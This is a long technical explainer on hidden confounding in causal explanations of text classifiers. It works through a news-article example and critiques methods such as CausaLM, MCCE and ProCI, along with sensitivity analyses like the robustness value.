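Suppose a newspaper's political line determines which figure it covers and which adjectives it uses, but affects its articles in no other way. The only path that could bias the estimate runs from the adjectives back to the political line, forward to the figure, and through the text to the score. Holding the figure fixed blocks this path, and the estimate is 0.20. The analyst doesn't need to measure the political line or know that it exists.

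The author's stance is harder to deal with. A supportive author chooses kinder adjectives, but also kinder verbs, quotations and facts. This creates a path from the adjectives back to the stance, then through the other wording to the score. Articles about the same political figure can still differ in stance, because both admirers and opponents write about that figure. Since the figure is not on the path, the backdoor criterion implies that the analyst must also control for the stance to block it.

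Bias can also remain when the analyst controls for the right concept but has inaccurate labels for it. A program that searches for a surname will miss articles that mention only "the senator" and will include articles about someone else with the same name. Suppose such errors affect 10% of the labels in every group of articles. Among the articles labelled as naming the figure, 97% of those with positive adjectives actually name the figure, compared with only 79% of those without. The figure's presence is therefore still correlated with the adjectives after adjustment, and the adjusted estimate is 0.27. So labels that are 90% accurate remove only a little over half of the bias. This problem is realistic because S-Learner and Approx, the two methods that did best on the CEBaB restaurant reviews, used concept labels that Abraham and colleagues predicted with a classifier.

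In the remaining case, controlling for the political figure creates the bias. This happens when the figure is a collider, for instance when an editor chooses a politician to suit both the tone and the topic of an article, and the topic is unlabelled. Holding the figure fixed then opens a path from the adjectives to the figure, back to the topic, and through the text to the score.

Suppose half of the articles have positive adjectives and, independently, half are about the economy. The figure appears in 80% of the articles with either feature or both, and in 20% of the rest. The model adds 0.20 for adjectives and 0.30 for the figure, as before, and 0.25 for the economy. Among the articles that name the figure, 50% of those with positive adjectives are about the economy, compared with 80% of those without. The estimated effect of adjectives in this group is therefore 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.125.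 Among the other articles, the shares are 50% and 20%, so the estimate is 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.275.

The weighted average is 0.18, close to the true direct effect. But an analyst who compared the two groups would conclude that the model responds less than half as strongly to adjectives when an article names the figure, even though the adjectives add 0.20 in every article. A plain difference of means would give 0.29, which is the correct total effect because the figure is also a mediator here.

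### The size of the bias

For a model that adds up the contributions of the concepts, one can calculate the bias exactly. Let A, F and S be 1 if an article has positive adjectives, names the figure and has a supportive stance, and let each β be the weight the model gives to a concept:

f = β_A × A + β_F × F + β_S × S

The analyst has labels for A and F, but not for S. Among articles with the same value z of F, the mean scores with and without positive adjectives are:

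E[f | A = 1, F = z] = β_A + β_F × z + β_S × P(S = 1 | A = 1, F = z)

E[f | A = 0, F = z] = β_F × z + β_S × P(S = 1 | A = 0, F = z)

The figure's term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. What remains is:

estimate = β_A + β_S × [P(S = 1 | A = 1, F = z) − P(S = 1 | A = 0, F = z)]

The bias equals the hidden concept's weight in the model multiplied by how much more common that concept is in texts with the treated concept than in texts without it, when the controls are held fixed. A flawed edit produces an error of the same form, but in that case the editor causes the difference in how common the hidden concept is.

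Suppose the model adds 0.25 for a supportive stance, and that 70% of articles with positive adjectives have a supportive stance, compared with 30% of those without. These percentages are the same whether or not the articles name the figure.

| Articles | Mean score with positive adjectives | Mean score without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure named | 0.675 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| Figure not named | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
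| All | 0.615 | 0.165 | 0.45 |

Holding the figure fixed now gives an estimate of 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.30, which is 50% larger than the true effect. The estimate is the same in both groups, so the table shows no sign of a problem.

A hidden stance such as irony can also conceal an effect. Ironic authors use flattering adjectives too ("a masterful performance"), and a classifier that can recognise irony should lower the score for it. If the classifier always adds 0.20 for positive adjectives, irony has a weight of −0.50, and irony is 40 percentage points more common in articles with positive adjectives, the estimated effect of the adjectives is 0.20 − 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.00. The analyst would wrongly report that the adjectives have no effect.

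The bias is zero if either factor is zero. A stance that is closely correlated with the adjectives causes no bias if the model doesn't respond to it, and a stance with a large weight causes none if it is equally common in both groups. With several hidden concepts, the total bias is the sum of the products, which can partly cancel each other.

Adding a correct control sometimes makes an estimate worse, because biases can cancel. If the hidden stance had a weight of −0.375, its bias would be −0.15. The plain difference of means would be 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20, which is correct only because the stance's bias cancels the figure's bias of +0.15. Controlling for the figure would remove the +0.15 but leave the stance's bias, and the estimate would fall to 0.05.

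The formula assumes that each concept has one fixed weight. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) do not make this assumption in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*. They study how one property of a text, such as humour, affects readers when the rest of the text has the same distribution with and without that property. The natural effect, by contrast, includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies the property, such as the optimism that tends to come with humour in film scripts. Any manageable representation of the rest of the text leaves out some information, which can bias the estimate. Lin and colleagues derive a limit on this bias that depends on how much the omitted information would help to predict the outcome and how much it would help to predict the treatment. These correspond to the weight and the difference in prevalence, respectively.

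They assume that all confounding is in the text, which is reasonable when researchers assign texts to readers at random. When explaining a model, this assumption holds automatically because the text is the model's only input.

### Removing more than the treated concept

Methods that alter the encoding instead of comparing texts are not immune. CausaLM continues the training of BERT on its usual language tasks, such as guessing masked words, and adds two more. One added classifier tries to predict the treated concept from the encoding, while the encoder learns to make it fail. Another tries to predict a control concept, and the encoder learns to help it succeed. In simplified form, training minimises:

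loss = language loss + control loss − λ × treated loss

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls as the treated concept becomes harder to predict, and λ sets the weight of this term. In the political example, Feder and colleagues suggest predicting the politician's political orientation as the control task.

Suppose positive adjectives are the treated concept and the author's stance has no control task. Even if the encoder dropped every trace of the adjectives, a classifier could use the stance to guess whether an article has positive adjectives and be right 70% of the time. Training therefore pushes the encoder to drop the stance too. The language tasks partly counteract this, since the stance helps predict masked words, but no term in the loss specifically preserves it.

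If the encoding loses both concepts, the estimated effect for a supportive article with positive adjectives is 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45. If it loses all of the adjectives' contribution but only half of the stance's, the estimate is 0.20 + 0.125 = 0.325. The error here is the hidden concept's weight times the proportion of that concept that training removed, so the bias now depends on how hard training pushes the encoder to drop the adjectives, as well as on the articles.

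Feder and colleagues found some evidence of this in an experiment on film reviews. They removed a film topic while protecting one other topic, then repeated the training with a second topic also protected. The estimated effect fell from 0.207 to 0.190 on the original mix of reviews, and from 0.260 to 0.247 on the moderately correlated one. They interpret the decrease as confounding that the single control had missed. But the extra control made almost no difference on the strongly correlated reviews, where one might have expected the most confounding; the estimate went from 0.605 to 0.607. The true effect of topics is unknown, so the remaining bias can't be measured.

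The CausaLM paper also compares its method with INLP, which removes a concept from the encoding without protecting any control concepts. For the template sentences about people's moods, the true effects of gender and race are known.

| Treated concept | Correlation with mood in the data | True effect | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | None by design | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
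| Race | None by design | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | Strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

INLP overestimated every effect, and Feder and colleagues suggest that this may be because it does not preserve the control concepts. That is doubtful as a full explanation because, in the third row, race had almost no effect on the output and no designed correlation with the mood, yet removing it with INLP changed the output by 0.591. More likely, INLP damaged information about the mood itself. The measure adds up absolute changes, so random damage to the encoding counts as an effect and never cancels out. The INLP estimates also came from a different classification algorithm, which could explain part of the overestimation.

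CausaLM did much better, and a classifier could still predict the control concepts from its encoding with accuracy only 2 to 10 percentage points lower than before. But Feder and colleagues point out that training may have affected other concepts they did not test. They built the mood sentences to contain no other confounders, whereas the reviews they used for adjectives may well contain some.

### MCCE and the missing concepts

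If the text contains the hidden concept, an encoding of the text might stand in for the missing label. Gao and Chen (2024) build an explanation method on this idea, the Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer (*MCCE*). In their causal graph, a variable U represents the complete state of the world and influences every concept, measured or not. The concepts generate the text, and the explained model takes the text as input. A path therefore runs from a measured concept back to U, forward to an unmeasured concept, and through the text to the model's output. Holding the other measured concepts fixed does not block this path.

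Gao and Chen assume that a weighted sum of all the concepts reproduces the model's output perfectly. Changing one concept from c to c′ then changes the output by (c′ − c) × β, where β is that concept's weight, so an accurate explanation needs accurate weights. The method has four steps:

1. Convert each text into a list of numbers, H, taken from a language model's last layer. The hypothesis is that H contains the information about all the concepts, including those without labels.
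2. Predict H from the measured concepts with a linear regression and keep only the remainder. The columns of this remainder are the pseudo-concepts.
3. Fit a linear regression, G, that predicts the explained model's output from the measured concepts and the pseudo-concepts together.
4. For a given text x, change the treated concept's value in the regression, and subtract the model's actual output on the original text, N(x).

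In symbols, with C for the table of measured concepts, steps 2 and 4 are:

pseudo-concepts = (I − P)H, where P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

estimate = G(c′, x) − N(x)

P is the matrix that replaces each column of H with its best linear prediction from C, so (I − P)H is the part of the encoding that the measured concepts cannot linearly predict. By construction, each pseudo-concept is orthogonal to every measured concept, meaning that the products of their values sum to zero over the collection. The analyst chooses how many pseudo-concepts to use. Gao and Chen found that using as many pseudo-concepts as measured concepts, or slightly more, worked best, but they have no theory to explain why.

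They tested MCCE on CEBaB by withholding the labels for one or two of the four restaurant aspects. They tried every choice of withheld aspects and explained three models. Each cell of the table gives the L2 error and then the cosine error, and lower is better for both.

| Explained model | Aspects withheld | Approx | S-Learner | Causal proxy model | MCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Two | 1.52 / 0.75 | 1.29 / 0.64 | 1.01 / 0.60 | 1.02 / 0.56 |
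| BERT | One | 1.52 / 0.75 | 1.10 / 0.60 | 0.98 / 0.56 | 0.99 / 0.57 |
| RoBERTa | Two | 1.48 / 0.72 | 1.30 / 0.65 | 0.99 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.57 |
| RoBERTa | One | 1.48 / 0.72 | 1.15 / 0.60 | 0.99 / 0.57 | 0.95 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3 | Two | 1.32 / 0.64 | 0.95 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.55 | 0.82 / 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | One | 1.32 / 0.72 | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.57 | 0.78 / 0.51 |

MCCE's L2 error was 10% to 25% lower than S-Learner's and about the same as the causal proxy model's. The causal proxy model needs human edits to train, while MCCE needs only the original reviews. Gao and Chen conclude that the pseudo-concepts reduce the bias from unmeasured concepts.

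There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The errors are much larger than in the original CEBaB experiments, where Approx had an L2 error of 0.81 for BERT, so the two sets of results are not comparable. Also, the three rival methods' cosine errors and standard deviations in the last row are identical to those for RoBERTa in the row for one withheld aspect, which may be a copying mistake.

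### Less bias or a better fit?

The conclusion about bias conflicts with a basic property of least squares, the method that MCCE uses to fit its regression. Let C be the measured concepts, D the pseudo-concepts and y the outputs of the explained model. The least-squares weights have to satisfy:

CᵀC β_C + CᵀD β_D = Cᵀy

The pseudo-concepts are orthogonal to the measured ones, so CᵀD is zero and the second term disappears. This leaves β_C = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀy, the same weights as in a regression without pseudo-concepts. Adding pseudo-concepts therefore cannot remove confounding from the measured concepts' weights.

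The stance example shows what happens instead. Suppose the encoding is ideal and consists of a single number, the stance itself. The adjectives predict a supportive stance with probability 0.30 + 0.40 × A, so if R is the remainder, S = 0.30 + 0.40 × A + R. Substituting this into the model's score gives:

f = 0.20 × A + 0.30 × F + 0.25 × S = 0.075 + 0.30 × A + 0.30 × F + 0.25 × R

Both versions reproduce every score exactly. The version with the pseudo-concept R gives the adjectives a weight of 0.30 because it attributes to them everything they share with the stance. Residualization, which Feldman and colleagues use to remove information about the treatment from an encoding, did the same with the political figure.

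The improvement in the table must then come from somewhere else, and the fourth step of the method is the likely source. MCCE subtracts the explained model's actual output, not the regression's own prediction for the original text. The error of its estimate therefore has two parts:

error = (c′ − c) × (estimated weight − true weight) − [N(x) − G(c, x)]

The first part is the confounding bias. The second is the regression's error in predicting the model's output on the original text, which shrinks as the fit improves.

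In their experiments, Gao and Chen used the same formula for S-Learner, so its estimates include all of its misfit. Abraham and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used versions of S-Learner that subtract the regression's own prediction, which removes the misfit from the estimates. For example, the model's output for a supportive article that names the figure and has positive adjectives is 0.75, and without the adjectives it would be 0.55.

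| Method | Predicted score without adjectives | Score subtracted | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Learner, minus the model's output | 0.375 | 0.75 | −0.375 |
| S-Learner, minus its own prediction | 0.375 | 0.675 | −0.30 |
| MCCE, pseudo-concept held fixed | 0.45 | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| True effect | 0.55 | 0.75 | −0.20 |

MCCE is more accurate than the S-Learner in the first row but only matches the S-Learner in the second row. MCCE and the second-row S-Learner are both still off by 0.10 because of the stance. If the encoding were imperfect, MCCE would add some misfit of its own.

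Other results in the paper are consistent with this reading. When Gao and Chen trained MCCE to predict the reviews' star ratings directly, it scored almost as well as the fine-tuned models. With two aspects withheld, for example, its F1 was 0.71 and BERT's was 0.72. So the pseudo-concepts carry a lot of information about the output. On BERT, withholding a second aspect raised S-Learner's L2 error from 1.10 to 1.29 but MCCE's only from 0.99 to 1.02, as one would expect if a regression on fewer concepts predicts the model's output less accurately. But stronger confounding could also raise S-Learner's error, and the algebra is not exact for S-Learner because it uses a logistic regression. Running S-Learner with its own prediction subtracted, on the same reviews and with the same aspects withheld, would show how much of the gain is left. The published comparison does not include that run.

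The formula for a new text calculates the pseudo-concepts from the text's concept values, so the analyst could also recalculate them after changing the adjectives. The remainder for this article would then rise from 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 to 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and the estimate would be −0.20, which is correct. But recalculating undoes the orthogonality and gives the same result as an ordinary regression on the measured concepts and the full encoding. It works here because the encoding contains only the stance. The encoding of a real article also contains the adjectives, so the regression could not separate the effect of their label from the effect of their traces in H. This is the lack of overlap that comes from controlling for the whole text. The regression's weights, which Gao and Chen present as a global explanation of the model, would be biased in either case.

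The causal proxy model deals with unmeasured concepts by learning from pairs of reviews in which a person changed one aspect and tried to leave everything else alone, which also holds the unlabelled aspects fixed. That may be why withholding labels hardly affected it. Wu and colleagues also trained proxies on pairs of different reviews, matched on their labelled aspects. For BERT, the L2 error of one version was 0.63 with matched pairs and 0.45 with human edits. Unlabelled concepts that differ within the matched pairs could explain some of this gap, but the proxies trained on human edits also benefited from training on the kind of text they were tested on.

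### Confounders that the text only partly reveals

Medicine has a related problem when a doctor or chatbot has to predict a treatment's effect from a patient's own description. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) considers a system trained on full medical records and then used on messages such as "I feel dizzy". The records contain the confounders, such as blood pressure, which influences both the choice of drug and the outcome, but the messages reveal them only in part.

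Let X be the confounders in the record, T the text, and A the treatment. Let μ₁(X) and μ₀(X) be the expected outcomes with and without treatment for a patient with confounders X. If an analyst compares treated and untreated patients who wrote the same text t, the bias is:

bias(t) = (E[μ₁(X) | A = 1, T = t] − E[μ₁(X) | T = t]) − (E[μ₀(X) | A = 0, T = t] − E[μ₀(X) | T = t])

The first bracket is how much better or worse the treated patients would do under treatment than everyone who wrote that text would. The second makes the same comparison for untreated patients without treatment. If the text revealed everything relevant about X, both brackets would be zero.

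For a linear outcome, this reduces to the formula for the stance, with the figure's label in place of the text and the stance in place of X. Of the 550 articles that name the figure, 59% are supportive, compared with 70% of those with positive adjectives and 30% of those without. The brackets are 0.25 × (0.70 − 0.59) and 0.25 × (0.30 − 0.59). Subtracting the second from the first cancels the 59% and leaves 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10.

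Ma and colleagues correct the bias by estimating the effects from the full records first and averaging afterwards:

effect given text t = E[effect given X | T = t]

The method estimates each patient's treatment effect from the record, has an LLM write a message such a patient might send, and trains a regression to predict the effect from that message. The message can leave out a lot of information because the regression estimates the average effect for the patients who would write it, and no longer has to compare treated with untreated patients.

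Ma and colleagues tested this on data from a large stroke trial and from intensive care patients, simulating part of the data so that the true effects were known. Their method's error in patients' estimated effects was 0.116 on the stroke data, compared with 0.192 for the best method that used only the text. On the intensive care data, the errors were 0.179 and 0.274. The method still did better when they changed the LLM or the style of the messages. But real patients may write differently from an LLM, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this could require further adjustment.

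A similar correction would work for the news articles, but only if the analyst already suspected that the stance matters. The analyst could pay people to label the stance in 200 of the 1,000 articles, chosen at random, and use those labels to estimate its weight in the model and its difference in prevalence. If these were about 0.25 and 0.40, subtracting their product would lower the estimate for the whole collection from 0.30 to about 0.20.

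## How can a modeller check for hidden confounding?

Some checks can reveal that an estimate is wrong, and others can show how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Most of these checks need no counterfactual texts. No check can rule out a hidden confounder, because it may be a concept nobody has thought of.

### Testing what the encoder has forgotten

CausaLM's altered encoding should lose only the treated concept. Feder and colleagues tested this with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a concept from an encoding. Some probes for the treated concepts were almost 100% accurate on the ordinary encodings. On the altered encodings, the probes for gender and adjectives did only slightly better than chance, and accuracy for the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points.

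If a probe can still find the treated concept, the estimate may miss part of the effect. If it can no longer find a control concept, the estimate may include some of that concept's effect. Even a 10-point fall in accuracy can matter. Suppose a probe's accuracy at detecting the political figure falls from 100% to 90%. If the probe is right half the time when the encoding has lost the figure, and always right otherwise, the encoding has lost the figure in 20% of articles. With a weight of 0.30 for the figure, the average loss in articles that name it is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, which the analyst would wrongly attribute to the adjectives.

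The right target for a probe's accuracy on the treated concept is also sometimes above chance. In the example of 1,000 articles, knowing only whether an article names the figure is enough to guess correctly 75% of the time whether it has positive adjectives. A probe should therefore reach 75% on an encoding that drops the adjectives but keeps the figure. If it reaches only 50%, the encoding has probably lost the figure too.

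Probes cannot detect the loss of a concept that nobody tests. An analyst who suspects a particular concept, such as the author's stance, can label it in a few hundred articles and train another probe. Feder and colleagues add that a probe measures whether a classifier can use the information in an encoding, not how the encoding stores it. They recommend probes only as a sanity check.

A modeller can also test more broadly whether the encoder still predicts masked words. Encoders with adjectives or topics removed predicted them slightly better than an encoder given ordinary extra training, and one with gender removed did only slightly worse. This makes severe general damage unlikely, but an average over all words could hide the loss of one concept.

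### How much would the output move anyway?

Retraining an encoder changes a classifier's outputs even if the training removes no concept. To measure this effect, Feder and colleagues also trained a version of BERT on the same texts with only the masked-word task. The difference between this version's outputs and those of the original model is a baseline for CausaLM's estimates.

The baseline matters most for small effects. Suppose retraining alone raises half of the scores by 0.03 and lowers the other half by 0.03. CausaLM averages absolute changes, so a concept with no effect would get an estimate of 0.03. A concept that adds 0.20 would still get an estimate of 0.20, the average of 0.23 and 0.17. For race in the mood sentences, CausaLM estimated 0.046 when the true effect was 0.014. If the baseline were close to 0.046, that estimate would be no evidence of an effect, but the tables that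 compare estimates with true effects do not include the baseline.

Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on reviews with a strong correlation between a topic and the sentiment, then tested them on the original mix of reviews. Accuracy was 58.4% with the original encoder, 56.4% after ordinary retraining and 74.2% after removing the topic. The extra training therefore cannot explain the improvement.

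Another baseline is the estimated effect of something that should have no effect. Feder and colleagues ran a rough version of this check in the same experiments, although they do not present it as such. They removed a film topic from the encoding and estimated its effect on five kinds of review.

| Reviews | Average share of the film topic | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 28.1% | 0.207 |
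| DVDs | 22.5% | 0.185 |
| Books | 1.4% | 0.185 |
| Kitchen appliances | 0.2% | 0.147 |
| Electronics | 0.3% | 0.140 |

Feder and colleagues take it as a good sign that the effect is largest for films and smallest for unrelated products. But the topic is almost absent from reviews of kitchen appliances, and removing it still changed the output for them by 0.147, about 70% of the effect for films. Some of this change could be genuine, because the encoder also loses the information that a review is not about films. The rest could come from retraining or from other concepts that the encoder lost.

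When comparing existing texts, an analyst can use a fact missing from the model's input as the irrelevant concept. For example, the page on which a newspaper printed an article cannot itself affect the score. Suppose that among articles with the same figure and adjectives, those on the front page are 20 percentage points more likely to have a supportive stance. If the model adds 0.25 for that stance, front-page articles will score 0.05 higher on average. The analyst then knows that some unmeasured concept affects the scores, but not whether it is related to the adjectives.

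A difference of zero would be weaker evidence, because the hidden concept might be equally common on every page. In *Making sense of sensitivity* (2020), Cinelli and Hazlett make the same point about such placebo tests in general, calling them "certainly not dispositive".

### Leaving out a control on purpose

An analyst can also drop a measured control and see how much the estimate changes. In the example with a hidden supportive stance, the estimate for positive adjectives is 0.30 with the figure held fixed and 0.45 without. A hidden concept similar to the figure might therefore account for about 0.15, or half of the 0.30 estimate. If dropping one ordinary control changed the estimate by 0.30 or more, the conclusion would be fragile.

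The shift from dropping a control is only a guide, since the hidden concept could be stronger than any measured one. A small shift can also mislead if the dropped control has little to do with the treated concept.

A modeller can also train a classifier to predict from the remaining words whether an article has positive adjectives. If it can, other concepts must vary with the adjectives. Li, Culotta and Mattei (2026), in *Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings*, tested this idea on reviews of American schools. The treatment was whether a school's reviews mentioned bullying. They created a confounder by inserting sentences about academic problems into the reviews of some schools, and varied how closely it was related to the treatment.

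Li and colleagues tested settings with different strengths of confounding. In a weak setting, one could predict the treatment from the confounder alone 60% of the time, and in the strongest, 90% of the time. Their classifier's accuracy rose from about 62% to 83% between these settings. They conclude that this accuracy can indicate the strength of confounding in real data.

However, an analyst who compares only accuracy can miss a confounder. In the news example, predicting positive adjectives from the figure alone is 75% accurate, and adding the stance leaves accuracy at 75%. The stance changes only how confident the prediction is. For articles that name the figure, the probability of positive adjectives is 73% without knowing the stance, 86% if the stance is supportive and 53% if it is not. The analyst should therefore also compare predicted probabilities. A concept that predicts the adjectives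 still causes no bias unless the explained model responds to it.

### How strong would the hidden concept have to be?

Sensitivity analysis calculates how much hidden confounding it would take to change a conclusion. According to Cinelli and Hazlett, few researchers do this. They found 64 papers from 2017 in three leading political science journals that relied on a causal strategy other than a randomised experiment, and only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

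Their example is a survey of refugees from Darfur. People injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of support for peace. A critic might object that people in the village centre were more likely to be injured and also had different attitudes. The bias from such a confounder is its "impact times its imbalance", just as the bias from a hidden concept is its weight in the model times its difference in prevalence. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to add about 0.4 to the index to explain the whole result. Someone who knows the villages can judge whether that is plausible.

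For the adjectives, the product would have to reach 0.30 to reduce the estimate to zero.

| Difference in prevalence of the hidden concept | Weight it would need in the model |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.375 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 |

The difference in prevalence cannot exceed 1, so a binary concept with a weight below 0.30 could not eliminate the effect by itself.

These units are awkward for several hidden concepts at once, or for one without a natural scale. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore restate the bias in terms of variation. Let r_A be the share of the variation in adjectives that the hidden concept explains, after accounting for the figure. Let r_Y be the share of the variation in scores that it explains, after accounting for the figure and the adjectives. Then:

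size of bias = √(r_Y × r_A / (1 − r_A)) × s_Y / s_A

Here s_Y and s_A are the standard deviations left in the scores and the adjectives after the same adjustments. In the example, s_Y is 0.115 and s_A is 0.432.

The robustness value, RV, is the share that a hidden concept would have to explain of both to reduce the estimate to zero:

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t| / √df

The t-value is the estimate divided by its standard error. The degrees of freedom, df, are roughly the number of texts minus the number of fitted coefficients. Standard software reports both. A regression of the 1,000 scores on the adjectives and the figure gives t = 35.7 and df = 997, so f is 1.13 and the robustness value is 66%. With 4,000 articles in the same proportions, t would double, but the robustness value would stay the same.

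| Hidden concept | Share of remaining variation in adjectives | Share of remaining variation in scores | Bias | Effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supportive stance in the example | 12% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| One at the robustness value | 66% | 66% | 0.30 | 0 |
| One that explains all remaining variation in scores | 56% | 100% | 0.30 | 0 |

A classifier's score depends only on the text, so any variation the regression leaves unexplained comes from something in the text. The last row, which assumes that a confounder explains all of this variation, is therefore a sensible standard for explaining a model, though it would be extreme in a study of people, where some of the variation in the outcome is chance. By that standard, hidden concepts would have to explain 56% of the remaining variation in adjectives to eliminate the effect.

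An analyst can judge whether 56% is plausible by comparing it with how much a measured control explains. *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) notes that ruling out confounding that large in this way considerably strengthens the case for an estimate. Here the measured control is the figure, which explains 25% of all variation in the adjectives. A hidden concept unrelated to the figure that explained another 25% would explain about a third (34%) of the 75% that the figure leaves. Even if it also explained all the remaining variation in scores, the bias would be 0.19 and an effect of 0.11 would remain.

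Inserting the figure's own shares into the formula can seriously underestimate the bias, as Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn in *sensemakr*, a guide to software for these calculations. Here the shares are 25% for the adjectives and 56% for the scores, which give a bias of only 0.12. The formal version in *sensemakr* corrects the 25% to 34% and makes a similar correction for the outcome.

None of this shows whether such a concept exists. The calculation also assumes the causal graph is correct, so it won't detect a control that is a mediator or a collider.

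### Testing a suspect by editing

An analyst explaining a model can edit a suspected confounder and see whether the output changes, because the confounder is in the text and the model is available to run. Someone studying Darfur cannot move people to the village centre to see whether their attitudes change. To test the author's stance, the analyst could take 50 articles and rewrite the verbs and quotations that express it, leaving the figure and the adjectives alone. The average change in the model's output estimates the weight of the stance.

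If the weight is 0.02, the stance cannot cause a bias of more than 0.02, however closely it is related to the adjectives. If the weight is 0.25, the analyst should label the stance in a sample of articles to estimate the difference in its prevalence. The edits can have side effects, and they only test concepts that someone already suspects.

Editing the adjectives would often be simpler than editing the stance. The test is more useful when the treated concept is hard to rewrite and the suspected confounder is easy. For example, an analyst who estimates the effect of the political figure from existing articles could edit the adjectives in some of them to see how much bias the adjectives could cause.

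### Asking a language model for the missing concept

*Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method, ProCI, that uses an LLM to propose missing confounders and fill in their values. It is designed for studies of people, such as whether job training helps them find work. The method repeats these steps:

1. The LLM reads descriptions of the treatment, the outcome and the measured variables, and names a plausible missing confounder. For job training, its suggestions included access to childcare and a criminal record.
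2. It chooses a type of probability distribution for the new variable, then sets the distribution for each person from their measured variables, treatment and outcome. The program draws a value from it.
3. The LLM guesses what each person's outcome would have been with the other treatment.
4. A statistical test checks whether the treatment is independent of the two outcomes once the measured and invented variables are held fixed. If not, the process starts again with another confounder.

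The researchers tested ProCI with two LLMs and five estimation methods. One dataset combines a randomised trial of job training with a larger group of people outside the trial, so the trial provides a reference for the true effect. The table gives the error, on held-out data, in the estimated effect of training on the people who received it.

| Estimation method | Without ProCI | With GPT-4o | With DeepSeek-R1 |
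|---|---|---|---|
| S-Learner | 0.088 | 0.083 | 0.071 |
| Propensity score matching | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.129 |
| TARNet | 0.147 | 0.322 | 0.066 |
| CFR-Wass | 0.149 | 0.040 | 0.114 |
| ESCFR | 0.225 | 0.323 | 0.129 |

The researchers claim consistent improvements, but the error rose in three of the ten comparisons and more than doubled in one. In another test, they removed up to six of the seven measured variables. The error of CFR-Wass grew as they removed more variables, while with ProCI it stayed fairly stable.

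The main risk is that the LLM derives the values from the outcome. In one illustration, it infers that a patient has a high income partly because the patient recovered well after surgery. Holding this inferred income fixed also partly fixes the recovery, which can hide a real effect of the surgery. If the invented variable exactly copies the outcome, the estimated effect is always zero.

The paper's checks do not remove this concern. The invented variables contain more information about the treatment and the outcome than random ones do, but this is unsurprising when the LLM used both to create them. The independence test relies on outcomes that the same LLM guessed. The justification for the test also assumes that the LLM's general knowledge covers every relevant hidden confounder, which is close to assuming that no hidden confounding remains.

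The first step is the most useful for explaining a text model. An LLM could suggest that the author's stance or irony is missing from the causal graph. Annotators could then label that concept from the article, without seeing the explained model's score. The analyst could edit the article to test how much the concept affects that score.

### What to report

A report on a causal explanation should include the causal graph and a reason for each control, including any obvious candidate the analyst left out. Feder and colleagues expect different control concepts to give different estimates and to affect decisions based on them. Readers therefore need the estimate under each graph that a reasonable critic might propose. For the adjectives, with the stance labelled in a sample of articles, these could be:

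| Assumed graph | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The figure influences the adjectives, with no hidden confounder | Hold the figure fixed | 0.30 |
| The adjectives influence the figure, with no hidden confounder | Plain difference of means, for the total effect | 0.45 |
| The figure and the author's stance both influence the adjectives | Hold the figure fixed and subtract the bias from the stance | 0.20 |

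The modeller should also report how much confounding would overturn the conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett propose including the robustness value in every regression table, next to the share of variation in the outcome that only the treatment explains. Here, the two values are 66% and 56%, and the comparison with the figure puts them in context. All three estimates are positive, so the claim that positive adjectives raise the score holds under each graph, but the claim that they raise it by at least 0.25 fails under the third.
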